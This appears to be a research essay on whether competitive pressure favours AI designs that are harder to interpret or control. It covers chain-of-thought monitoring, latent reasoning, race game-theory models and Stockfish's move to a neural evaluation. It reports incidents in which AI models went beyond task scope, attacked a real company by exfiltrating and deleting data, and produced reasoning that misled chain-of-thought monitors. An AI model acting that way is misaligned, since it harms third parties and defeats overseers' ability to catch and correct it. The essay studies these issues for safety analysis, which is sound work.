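# Whether competitive pressure selects against interpretable and controllable AI designs

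## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Some AI researchers hold that competition between developers, and between states, pushes them towards systems that perform better or cost less but are harder for people to understand, correct or stop. On this view, developers that keep to designs that are easier to oversee lose out to rivals that don't, and those designs gradually disappear, whether or not anyone wanted that.

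To a company, choosing a less interpretable model can look like an ordinary business decision. Suppose two candidate models solve the same share of programming tasks. One has to write out pages of working before it answers, which a monitoring program can read for signs of cheating or sabotage. The other does most of its working in internal arithmetic, writes a few lines and costs half as much to run. Customers see the answer and the bill, but seldom the working. A dispute about this kind of choice broke out in September 2026 over reports that OpenAI had built its GPT-6 Astra model with recurrent depth, an architecture that passes data through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, described the technique as commercially attractive because it gets better performance from a small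 model, but said it makes the reasoning harder to follow. Fortune (2026) noted that the saving came when many businesses were complaining about the cost of the most advanced models.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) takes the idea of selection from biology, using three conditions set out by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. AI development arguably meets all three, since companies build many different models, base the next generation on the successful ones and imitate each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes pressure during training, when an automatic procedure adjusts a model towards a better score, from pressure after release, when developers and users discard models that perform badly. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023),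 Hendrycks applies the argument to companies and militaries, and expects those that resist handing work to AI to lose out to those that hand it over. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will be selfish, which is a much stronger claim than that competition selects against interpretable and controllable designs. Lewontin's conditions also don't determine which traits spread, so selection would favour interpretable models if they sold better.

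### What a model computes and what it writes down

A large language model handles text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the list using its own weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The intermediate results are called activations. One trip through the whole stack is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass.

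A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can only do a limited number of sequential steps in a single forward pass. For harder problems, it can keep intermediate results in the text it writes. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, read both figures back as input, and add them to get 408. The text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought (CoT).

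*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's chain of thought (CoT) is useful to overseers. In the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information passes from earlier layers to later ones and can return to an earlier layer only through the tokens the model writes. Any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning must therefore pass through the CoT at some point. People can usually understand it there, because models learn from human writing to use words roughly as humans do. But the CoT may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and on easier tasks models don't need to write out their steps and do so only because they tend to. Overseers can also inspect a model's activations, but these are long lists of unlabelled numbers, and Korbak and colleagues judged that turning the study of them into dependable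 oversight tools would take further breakthroughs.

Models learn to use long chains of thought (CoTs) through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Outcome-based reinforcement learning scores only the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. It doesn't reward a CoT for being clear, or even for being in English. Process supervision also grades the reasoning steps.

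### Interpretable, controllable and the price of either

An AI system has an interpretable design if its developers built or trained it so that people can find out how it reaches its outputs. It has a controllable design if people can limit, correct and stop it, and it stays within the scope they gave it. Interpretability often helps with control. For example, a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can flag a suspicious action, and the developer can then block it or look more closely. But a system can have either property without the other.

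Anthropic's 2026 assessment of four security incidents describes how its model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during a hacking exercise against a fictional one. A configuration error had left the machine it was using connected to the internet. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the target as a real company, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the network could reach it. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The attack happened even though the model's reasoning was perfectly legible. However, the prompt had never said which systems were in scope, and the model went ahead much less often when Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute come closer to showing a pure failure of control. Financial Express' *AI can explain how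 it ‘thinks’* reports that in these tests GPT-6 Astra often acknowledged the scope of a simulated task in its reasoning and then went beyond it.

The same model also partly illustrates the reverse combination. OpenAI found it significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take unauthorised or destructive actions in browsing and workplace tests, although its chain of thought had become a weaker guide to its behaviour. A simpler example is an image classifier with millions of weights that nobody can explain. It can only output a label, and its operator can switch it off at any time.

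Legible text also doesn't prove that a system is interpretable. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic later concluded that it had been wrong to infer what the model believed from what it wrote. It also found that its new chain-of-thought monitors would have missed the incident because they accepted the model's stated reasoning.

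The term "CoT controllability" can be confusing because it refers to a model's ability to shape its own chain of thought (CoT) when instructed to, not to people's ability to control the model. High CoT controllability is bad for overseers, since a model that can shape its reasoning at will may show them reasoning that misleads them. This is why OpenAI titled its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

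The performance penalty is what a developer gives up in score, money, speed or computation by choosing the design that is easier to oversee. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives an example. The researchers trained a family of models with pretraining computation that varied a hundredfold, gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning, and compared them at matched levels of capability. In general, a smaller model that reasoned at length could replace a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model needed more computation per answer and lost a little capability, a penalty OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

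### Three disputed choices

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model carries out in its activations and does not write as text. "Neuralese" is the informal name for its extreme form. Latent reasoning is appealing because it is efficient. Writing a reasoning step down reduces thousands of numbers to a single token, and each token requires another forward pass. Korbak and colleagues warn that models built for latent reasoning might not need to put any of their reasoning into words. The degree of latent reasoning matters a great deal, though, because a model that can do somewhat more in each pass still has to write during a long task.

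Heavier outcome-based reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because it may keep the CoT honest while making it less readable. Korbak and colleagues fear that it lets the CoT drift away from readable language, because most of the training pressure no longer comes from human writing and judgement. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its CoT if training never grades the CoT. He sees the danger in supervising the reasoning, which teaches a model what its reasoning ought to look like.

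Greater agent autonomy, where a system acts through tools for longer and with fewer approvals, affects control more than interpretability. Every approval takes a person's time. Hendrycks imagines overseers who check carefully at first, find nothing to correct for months, and then drop the checks for efficiency. The volume of agent activity can also weaken oversight. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) cites a researcher's view that agents now generate more activity than humans can realistically monitor without help from more AI.

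### Four links

For any of these choices, the claim about competition holds only if four things are true.

1. The less overseeable design performs better or costs less. Without a performance penalty, rivalry gives nobody a reason to give up oversight. It might even favour the readable design, since developers who can read a CoT also find broken tests and bugs more easily.

2. Rivalry makes developers take that gain. A company with no competitors would also like a smaller computing bill, so the mere fact that a developer chose the cheaper design proves little. The telling evidence would be a developer that preferred the overseeable design and dropped it for fear of falling behind. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. This shows that standing relative to others shapes its research, but he does not say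 that OpenAI traded readability for position.

3. Oversight suffers as a result. Moving some reasoning out of the text harms overseers only if they relied on that text and cannot replace it. Pachocki hopes that monitors with direct access to a network's activations can make up some of the loss. If they could make up all of it, the design would be harder to read and no harder to oversee.

4. No counter-pressure from buyers, law or self-interest offsets the gain. There are candidates. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice turns the evaluation of monitorability into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck on AI progress itself, which would give a developer a selfish reason to pay for it. Interests can also coincide by luck. OpenAI hid the CoT of its first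 reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to shield it from pressure to make it look good, and secondarily to stop others from training their models on it. That protected the company's own view of the reasoning and closed it to everybody else.

### Other explanations for lost oversight

Models can become harder to oversee for reasons that have little to do with a choice between designs. The most serious alternative explanation is rising capability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining raises no-CoT capability, meaning what a model can do without writing out its reasoning before it answers. Some architecture changes also raised it, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase CoT controllability. OpenAI treats both measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability, which it expects to keep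 declining as models grow more intelligent. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports OpenAI's position that greater capability, not recurrent depth, explains GPT-6 Astra's loss of monitorability. OpenAI's later study is compatible with that position, but it also lists architecture as a general cause, so outsiders have no strong reason to accept the position without measurements of Astra itself.

A loss of monitorability that comes with greater capability does not have to be permanent. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model's chain of thought (CoT) for being informative about the model's output. This stage improved monitorability in three test models whose CoTs had become less monitorable through particular kinds of training. It is uncertain whether it would work on a leading model that has become capable enough not to need to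 write out its reasoning. If it did, a developer that skipped the stage to save money would be making the kind of choice that the claim describes.

A second possibility is accident. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that it had graded the CoT in some training runs of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, against its own policy. It found no clear reduction in monitorability. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. Competition may have contributed to such errors by making developers hurry, but the errors alone do not show that it did. OpenAI also told Axios that it had not deliberately made Astra write out less of its reasoning, but a lack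 of intent does not rule out selection. In biology, variants arise by chance, and selection affects which of them last. It would be evidence of selection if a developer discovered such a change and kept it because the model does well, rather than reversing it.

Developers may also not know what they are giving up. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research into monitorability was at an early stage, and that nobody could say how much training pressure a chain of thought tolerates before it degrades. Outsiders know even less, so Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, wants companies to publish externally verified information on how much latent reasoning their architectures allow.

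These explanations lead to different expectations. If capability is the whole cause, equally capable models should be about equally hard to monitor, whatever their architecture and however much their developers compete. If the cause is accident, the problem should end once somebody finds it, and if the cause is ignorance, it should ease as measurement improves. If competition is the cause, we should find developers who know that a design weakens oversight, have a workable alternative, and still reject it. The causes can also combine. A race may speed up capability gains, which may then erode oversight. Competition would then be indirectly responsible, even if no developer ever chose an opaque design over a readable one.

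### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models show what would follow if developers weighed speed against safety in a certain way, but they cannot show that real developers do. The history of AI methods shows which approaches won, though usually several causes, such as cheaper computers and larger datasets, are hard to separate. Controlled experiments are the best measure of the performance penalty, but their scope is narrow. When OpenAI compared small and large models, for example, it trained each model only once, tested capability on mathematics, science and coding, and did not account for how long a user waits for an answer. Experiments also cannot show why a company chose a design. Published records of deployed models describe the systems people use, but the company decides what to measure and often keeps the architecture secret. Statements and surveys are the most direct evidence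 of motive and the easiest to distort, since a developer may blame competition for a decision it would have made anyway. Cases in which a rule or an agreement changed the winning design come closest to testing whether competitive pressure can be countered, because researchers can compare behaviour before and after the change. Such cases are few, however, and a rule that worked for one technology may not work for another.

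## Formal models of races and of selection among designs

A simple game can show when competition favours an opaque design. Two developers compete for a prize worth V, and each chooses either a legible or an opaque design. If they choose the same kind, each has an even chance of winning. If only one chooses opaque, its chance rises by d and its rival's falls by d. Each opaque design also adds a probability r of an accident in which both developers lose c, regardless of who caused it.

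Going opaque raises a developer's expected prize money by dV and its expected accident losses by rc. Neither amount depends on the rival's choice, so whenever dV is greater than rc, the opaque design is dominant, meaning that it is better against either kind of rival. With V = 100, c = 100 and r = 0.02, rc is 2 and a developer's expected payoff is as follows.

| Own design | Rival's design | Payoff if d = 0.05 | Payoff if d = 0.01 |
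|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | Legible | 50 | 50 |
| Opaque | Legible | 53 | 49 |
| Legible | Opaque | 43 | 47 |
| Opaque | Opaque | 46 | 46 |

When the performance penalty for legibility, d, is 0.05, a developer gains 3 by going opaque, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go opaque and their advantages cancel, but each now bears the risk from two opaque systems, so each gets 46 instead of 50. When d is 0.01, a developer would lose 1 by going opaque, so both stay legible. The rivalry is equally intense in both cases, and the outcome differs only because d is above 0.02 in the first and below it in the second.

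The accident risk, r, matters just as much. If other tools could fully replace the oversight that an opaque design removes, r would be zero. Both developers would then choose opaque designs for even the slightest advantage, and neither would be worse off.

### Racing to be first

A developer in the game above has only two options, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) each of n teams can choose any safety level s between 0 and 1. Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e =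 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), or full safety if µ is at least en. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

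Here µ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping, which corresponds to a small d in the two-developer game. When µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. With µ = 1.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
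|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Lower enmity between teams always makes the race safer or leaves it unchanged. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

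Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes the race in *Racing to the Precipice* more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If all capabilities are public, the leader keeps only as much safety as its margin over the second team allows, which is little when the race is close. But this result depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, vary how decisive a small lead is. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that publishing capabilities lowers the risk unless the race is highly decisive. A market in which the second-best model still finds plenty of customers is much less decisive than the race in *Racing to the Precipice*.

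### What safety costs, and who pays for accidents

Both models so far take it for granted that safety slows a developer down. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, turn that assumption into a variable. Their developers buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

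s = A × X^α × p^(−θ),

where X is the computing power it spends on safety, p is its performance, A is a constant and α describes how well safety spending pays off. The exponent θ stands for what they call the safety tax. If θ is positive, every gain in performance makes the system harder to keep safe. If θ is negative, performance and safety rise together, which might happen where customers reject unsafe products. Their example is the self-driving car.

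Whether cheaper computing power reduces the risk of disaster depends on θ. If safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, doubling all spending multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 1.4 when θ is 0 and by about 0.7 when θ is 2. Accordingly, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price for computing power makes identical developers safer when θ is above 1 and less safe when it is below 1.

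Jensen and colleagues also find that a very large subsidy to a single developer pushes the risk of disaster towards zero. Its competitors can no longer keep up, so it can stop chasing performance and spend on safety. This result requires the prize to be fixed, because a developer that wanted better performance for its own sake would not relax just because its rivals had fallen behind. A modest subsidy can lower overall safety, even when it goes to the somewhat more careful developer. They tested these claims numerically at many settings but did not prove them.

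A common reply to the race argument is that safety is a product feature. A negative θ represents this view, as does a negative d in the two-developer game, where rivalry then spreads the legible design. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the same idea through the risk of exposure. Developers share a market in proportion to their speed, but one that ignores precautions may be found out, and then nobody uses its product and it earns nothing in that round. If a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, it takes 60% of the market. A one-in-six chance of exposure is enough to cancel its gain over an even split, not counting what the precautions cost. This is a low threshold, but someone must be able to detect the carelessness, and customers seldom see a model's workings.

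Another reply is that accidents often hurt the developer that causes them. The two-developer game already includes this effect, since each developer counts its own loss c. Making the developer that caused the accident also compensate its rival would raise the expected loss from going opaque from 2 to 4. With d = 0.05, the gain of 5 would still be larger. Either developer would choose the legible design only if its total loss from causing an accident exceeded 250.

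Race games with human or AI players show how large such a deterrent may need to be. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which unsafe development pays more than safe development in every round, and the only deterrent is a growing risk of a setback to the developer itself. For the same kind of game, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares two fixed strategies, always safe and always unsafe. Both developers choose to be unsafe if the risk of a setback to an always-unsafe developer is below about 51%, and both choose to be safe if it is above about 92%. Between those values, each developer does best by matching the other, so either outcome is stable.

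These thresholds are high because the faster developer takes the whole prize, so a developer that is unsafe when its rival is safe raises its chance of winning from even to nearly certain. In the two-developer game, that would mean a d of about 0.5, ten times the larger value used there. Whether real developers need such a strong deterrent depends on whether a design that is harder to oversee gives them a similar advantage.

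### Leaders, laggards and states

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when holding back is a viable choice for a competitor. Two states race to deploy a technology such as an AI weapon, and each state's knowledge of it advances by chance through three levels. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the top level can no longer cause a disaster. The leader can therefore win safely if it has time to reach that level, and in the meantime it can deploy a weaker, safer version. A laggard at the bottom level has only its riskiest version to deploy.

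How much time the leader has depends on enmity and on what the laggard can do with crude technology. In one worked case with low enmity (0.3), both states always deploy at the limit of their knowledge if doing so carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above 17% the laggard may be willing to wait, and above about 20% the leader waits too. When Stafford and colleagues raise enmity to 0.6, the leader deploys its weaker version even at the highest risks they consider.

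A laggard with little chance of winning tends to give up, which makes the race safer. A laggard is dangerous when it is desperate and has a real chance of winning. Catching up can make it more careful, because it can then compete in a safer way. A close race may therefore be safer than an unequal one if enmity is high. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a narrower gap between teams that know each other's capabilities always increases risk.

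The thresholds at 17% and 20% also imply that a safety improvement can increase the overall chance of disaster. Cutting the risk of full deployment from 25% to 16% would have this effect, because it would tempt two cautious states into deploying at their limit. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Similarly, a monitor that caught some of an opaque model's misbehaviour might make developers comfortable enough to release the model when they would otherwise have held it back.

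Most of the mathematics also applies to states, but the quantities change, because a company that loses a race loses revenue, while a state may fear for its security. Suppose that the loser of the two-developer game suffers a loss of L as well as missing the prize V. A developer then goes opaque if d(V + L) > rc. With d = 0.01, the two companies stayed legible. Two states with the same technology and L = 150 would both go opaque, since 0.01 × (100 + 150) is 2.5 and the expected loss from accidents is still 2. A penalty d that is too small to make companies go opaque could therefore be large enough to make rival states do so.

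States also have no government above them that could tax or fine a careless state. Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete their rivals. The remaining option is an agreement that both sides want to keep. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one in which the laggard agrees to leave a dangerous technology alone and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Stafford and colleagues' main results hold even when accidents mainly harm the state that causes them, because the reward for winning still gives both sides a reason to take risks that neither would take alone.

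### When the same developers meet again

The race in *Racing to the Precipice* ends when one developer wins. Actual developers release one model after another, so each can respond to what its rivals did last time. Suppose the two developers play the game with d = 0.05 repeatedly, and each stays legible until the other goes opaque, then goes opaque permanently. A developer that goes opaque first earns 53 in that round and 46 in every later round, instead of 50 throughout. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next round relative to the current one. Staying legible is at least as good if 50 ≥ 53 − 7δ, which means δ must be at least 3/7, or about 0.43, so even fairly impatient companies could stay legible.

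Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a developer cheats unnoticed for four rounds, it collects 53 in each, and δ must be at least 0.81 to deter it. If a developer expects the current round to settle the race permanently, it has no later rounds to lose, so the threat does not deter it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a formal model of AI competition. Fudenberg and Koh list Askell and colleagues (2019) among earlier analyses that had no formal model. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster can occur, which would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

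The outcome depends on the disaster rate, suitably averaged over a race. If the rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain a permanent slowdown to the pace of safety research. If it is above (1 − g)α, that slowdown is an equilibrium and racing regardless of circumstances is not. Between these cutoffs, both are equilibria and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. In this range, the threat of racing later is enough to hold both firms to the slower pace. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a rate of 0.9 and a firm with a slight lead that slows down while its rival never will. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced, but slowing down would have been the better choice if it had expected the rival to slow down too.

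Hidden progress weakens that threat here too. When a firm's internal models stay invisible until release, a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before the others react. In part of the middle range, cooperation survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh model firms' choice of speed, however. An agreement about designs might be harder to police, because outsiders can test how capable a released model is, but its developer may keep the architecture secret indefinitely.

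### Natural selection among designs

The race models assume that developers calculate, but selection, as Hendrycks applies it to AI, requires only Lewontin's three conditions, which he labels variation, retention and differential fitness. He points to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait becomes more or less common, and which has no term for genes. Web browsers fit the pattern as well as animals do. Chrome spread because users preferred it, and Microsoft eventually rebuilt its own browser on the same technology.

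When a few firms choose designs deliberately, the conditions for natural selection hold to different degrees. Retention is the easiest to satisfy. Hendrycks notes that developers reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments even when they train a new model from scratch. Differential fitness also holds. In one of his examples, operators are more likely to keep a system if it is so tied into daily operations that switching it off is a nuisance than if it is simple to switch off. This assumes that operators discover the inconvenience only after buying the system. A buyer who expects this inconvenience might pay more for a system that is simple to switch off.

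The case for variation is weaker, because Hendrycks expects many specialised agents but nearly all leading language models are transformers. He cites a theorem by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher that links the speed of adaptation to the amount of variation. If most developers build similar systems, selection has little to act on until somebody tries a different design. With only a handful of firms, one company's decision can also change the whole population at once.

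The larger difficulty is that deliberate breeding satisfies the same three conditions. *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks, argues that natural selection has limits as a guide to advanced AI. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry grants that selection works as well in computers as in living things. But in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs*, he compares AI development to the domestication of animals. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and he thinks developers can select for helpfulness in the same way, even in a highly competitive race.

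This is a good reply to the prediction that AIs will become selfish, but a weaker reply to the claim that competition favours opaque designs. Breeders select for traits they want and can observe, and a customer who wants cheap, correct answers may select an opaque model without wanting opacity. Hendrycks concedes that some economic incentives favour safety, but believes that the demand for performance outweighs them. He illustrates this with the history of AI methods and does not estimate how strong either influence is.

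Modest deliberate correction can stop opaque designs from spreading even when selection favors them. Suppose half of all models are opaque and each generation of developers copies opaque models 1.2 times as often as legible ones. After ten generations, 86% of models are opaque. If developers also convert one in ten opaque models to a legible design in every generation, the opaque share instead falls from half and settles at 40%. Whether developers would make that correction depends on what they would lose by making it and on what their rivals do. The race models describe this choice.

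### Numbers the models take as given

All these thresholds depend on values that the modellers picked to show how their equations behave. The d of 0.05 in the two-developer game is invented, as are the capability range µ and the enmity e in *Racing to the Precipice*. Jensen and colleagues can cite experiments on how performance grows with computing power, but they admit that far less research exists on how safety grows with it, and they try a range of values for θ without estimating it. Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety research as given, so their firms cannot buy more of it.

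Experiments can narrow down part of d by measuring the performance penalty. Converting that penalty into a chance of winning also requires knowing how customers respond to a slightly worse or more expensive model. The value of the prize and the degree of enmity depend on what developers and governments believe about the future, and they may misjudge the future or misreport their beliefs. The accident probability r is especially hard to estimate because it must be the additional risk that comes from the design being opaque. In most race models, developers choose how much to spend on safety, how fast to go or when to deploy, and there is no separate term for the risk from opacity.

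## The history of AI methods and Sutton's "bitter lesson"

In the race models, opaque designs spread only if they give developers a large enough advantage. The best-known account of which designs have won out in the history of AI is Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found modern reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that exploit more computation have performed far better than methods built on human knowledge.

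Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so the easiest way to improve a program is to build in what experts know. This works at first, and researchers find it satisfying. Over a longer period, computing power grows enormously, and the program built on expert knowledge stops improving while simpler methods benefit from the extra power. Sutton accepts that the two approaches need not conflict in principle. In practice, he thinks, researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and built-in knowledge complicates programs and makes them harder to scale up. Two methods seem to him to scale without limit: search, which explores many possibilities, and learning.

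He gives four main cases:

- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed.
- **Go.** Researchers first put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge. About 20 years after the chess result, programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves.
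- **Speech recognition.** In a competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Statistical methods that did far more computation won, and deep learning later took the same approach further.
- **Computer vision.** Early programs searched for edges and for simple shapes that people had defined. Neural networks that learn their own features replaced them.

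Sutton ends by saying that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He thinks researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or symmetries, and should build in only methods that let a system discover such things.

### From scale to opacity

The essay is about performance and doesn't mention oversight, but it is easy to turn into an argument against readable designs. The argument would be that people can read the knowledge that other people have written into a program, but such programs lose to programs that learn, so a developer that insists on readable programs will fall behind. Sutton's remark about minds seems to strengthen this argument, because knowledge that is too complex to write down may also be too complex to read once a network has learned it.

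This argument equates "hand-built" with "readable." A program with thousands of interacting hand-written rules can be too complex for anyone to follow, while a learning algorithm can produce a short decision tree that a person checks in a minute. Sutton's own chess example fits the argument badly, because computation beat expert knowledge in the 1997 match without an opaque network. Learning played little part in that program, and search is an explicit procedure. An engineer can print out the moves the program predicted and the score it gave to the final position. Nobody could check every position it searched, but the method was understandable.

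People can also find familiar ideas in networks that nobody designed to contain them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts in the program. Probes are small models trained to predict a concept from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They detected many human concepts, and simple ones, such as the value of the pieces, appeared earlier in training than subtler ones. McGrath and several of the same colleagues later taught four leading grandmasters new ideas drawn from AlphaZero. However, a successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the concept to choose a move, and the match with human ideas can be partial. In chess-playing transformers, researchers detected human concepts with up to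 85% accuracy in the early layers, but the deeper layers, which played better, resembled human thinking less.

The larger gap in the argument is that none of Sutton's cases isolates the effect of legibility. To show that legibility itself is a handicap, we would need to compare two methods that both improve with more computation and differ only in how easily people can read them. The losing methods in Sutton's cases were hand-built and also made less use of computation, so we can't tell from their defeat which of these mattered, let alone whether being readable did any harm. Experiments on models built to be interpretable, and on latent reasoning, come closer to this comparison.

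Sutton's explanation does not depend on competition. Cheaper computation would favour search and learning even if only one laboratory worked on AI. Competition mainly makes their advantage harder to ignore. Some chess researchers objected in 1997 that people did not play by brute-force search. They may have been right, but Deep Blue had still used it to beat Kasparov.

### How Stockfish lost its readable evaluation

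Stockfish, a free chess engine developed by volunteers, has long been among the strongest in the world. It is an unusually well-measured example of a learned component replacing a legible one. A chess engine has two main parts. The search explores possible continuations, and the evaluation gives each position the search reaches a numerical score for how good it is for one side.

Until 2020, Stockfish's evaluation was a formula written by experts. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) describes it, leaving aside some adjustments for the stage of the game, as a sum of 13 chess concepts:

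value of position s = c₁(s) + c₂(s) + … + c₁₃(s)

The concepts include material, king safety, mobility, threats and passed pawns. If material contributes +1.0, mobility +0.2, king safety −0.4 and the rest zero, the total is +0.8, and a player can see at once that an exposed king lowers this side's score by 0.4. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, an interactive guide had let anyone enter a position and browse these terms since April 2017.

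In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added NNUE, a small neural network whose design came from shogi (Japanese chess). *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network takes basic inputs and was trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. It runs quickly on ordinary processors because a typical move changes only part of the calculation. But an engine using the network usually examines only about half as many positions per second, so each evaluation has to be considerably better to compensate.

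The version with the network was stronger. In a test of 60,000 games, it won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a score of 63% if a draw counts as half a point. Chess players express such results as a difference in Elo rating, where a player rated D points higher can expect a score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). By this formula, 63% corresponds to a gap of about 93 points. A second test, with more thinking time and eight processor threads, gave a gap of 89 points.

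Stockfish's developers later estimated that the engine gained about 80 points a year over the five years to version 14. The first network was therefore worth more than a year of normal progress, especially since that average already includes the gains from neural evaluation. A rival engine whose developers refused to use a network would have fallen behind quickly.

The gap between Stockfish's hand-written evaluation and its neural network then widened. *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of the project's documentation, puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 rating points behind. In *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, Pohl (2025) tested version 16 with the hand-written evaluation over 14,000 games and rated it 295 points below the same version with the network.

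| Comparison | Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Network against hand-written evaluation, 2020 | 89 to 93 | 63% |
| Network against hand-written evaluation, Stockfish's later estimate | about 250 | 81% |
| Network against hand-written evaluation, Pohl's test | 295 | 85% |
| Keeping against removing the last use of the hand-written evaluation, 2023 | about 2 | 50.3% |

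The later figures overstate the performance penalty for legibility. Another forum member replied to Pohl that the developers had since tuned the search to work with the network, and that these changes might not suit the old hand-written formula. The developers had also stopped improving the formula when the network arrived, but kept improving the network for years. The 2020 tests probably understate the penalty, because the search had until then been developed around the formula.

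Stockfish, in the last row of the table, kept both evaluations for several versions. By 2023 it used the hand-written one only for positions that a large difference in material had nearly decided, where speed mattered more than accuracy. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that removing it made the engine roughly 2 points weaker in three tests of 100,000 games each. The developers removed the readable formula even though it still helped slightly, because it made up about a quarter of the code and they saw little reason to keep maintaining it. Developers can therefore drop a legible component even when it makes the product a little better, if keeping it takes effort they would rather spend elsewhere.

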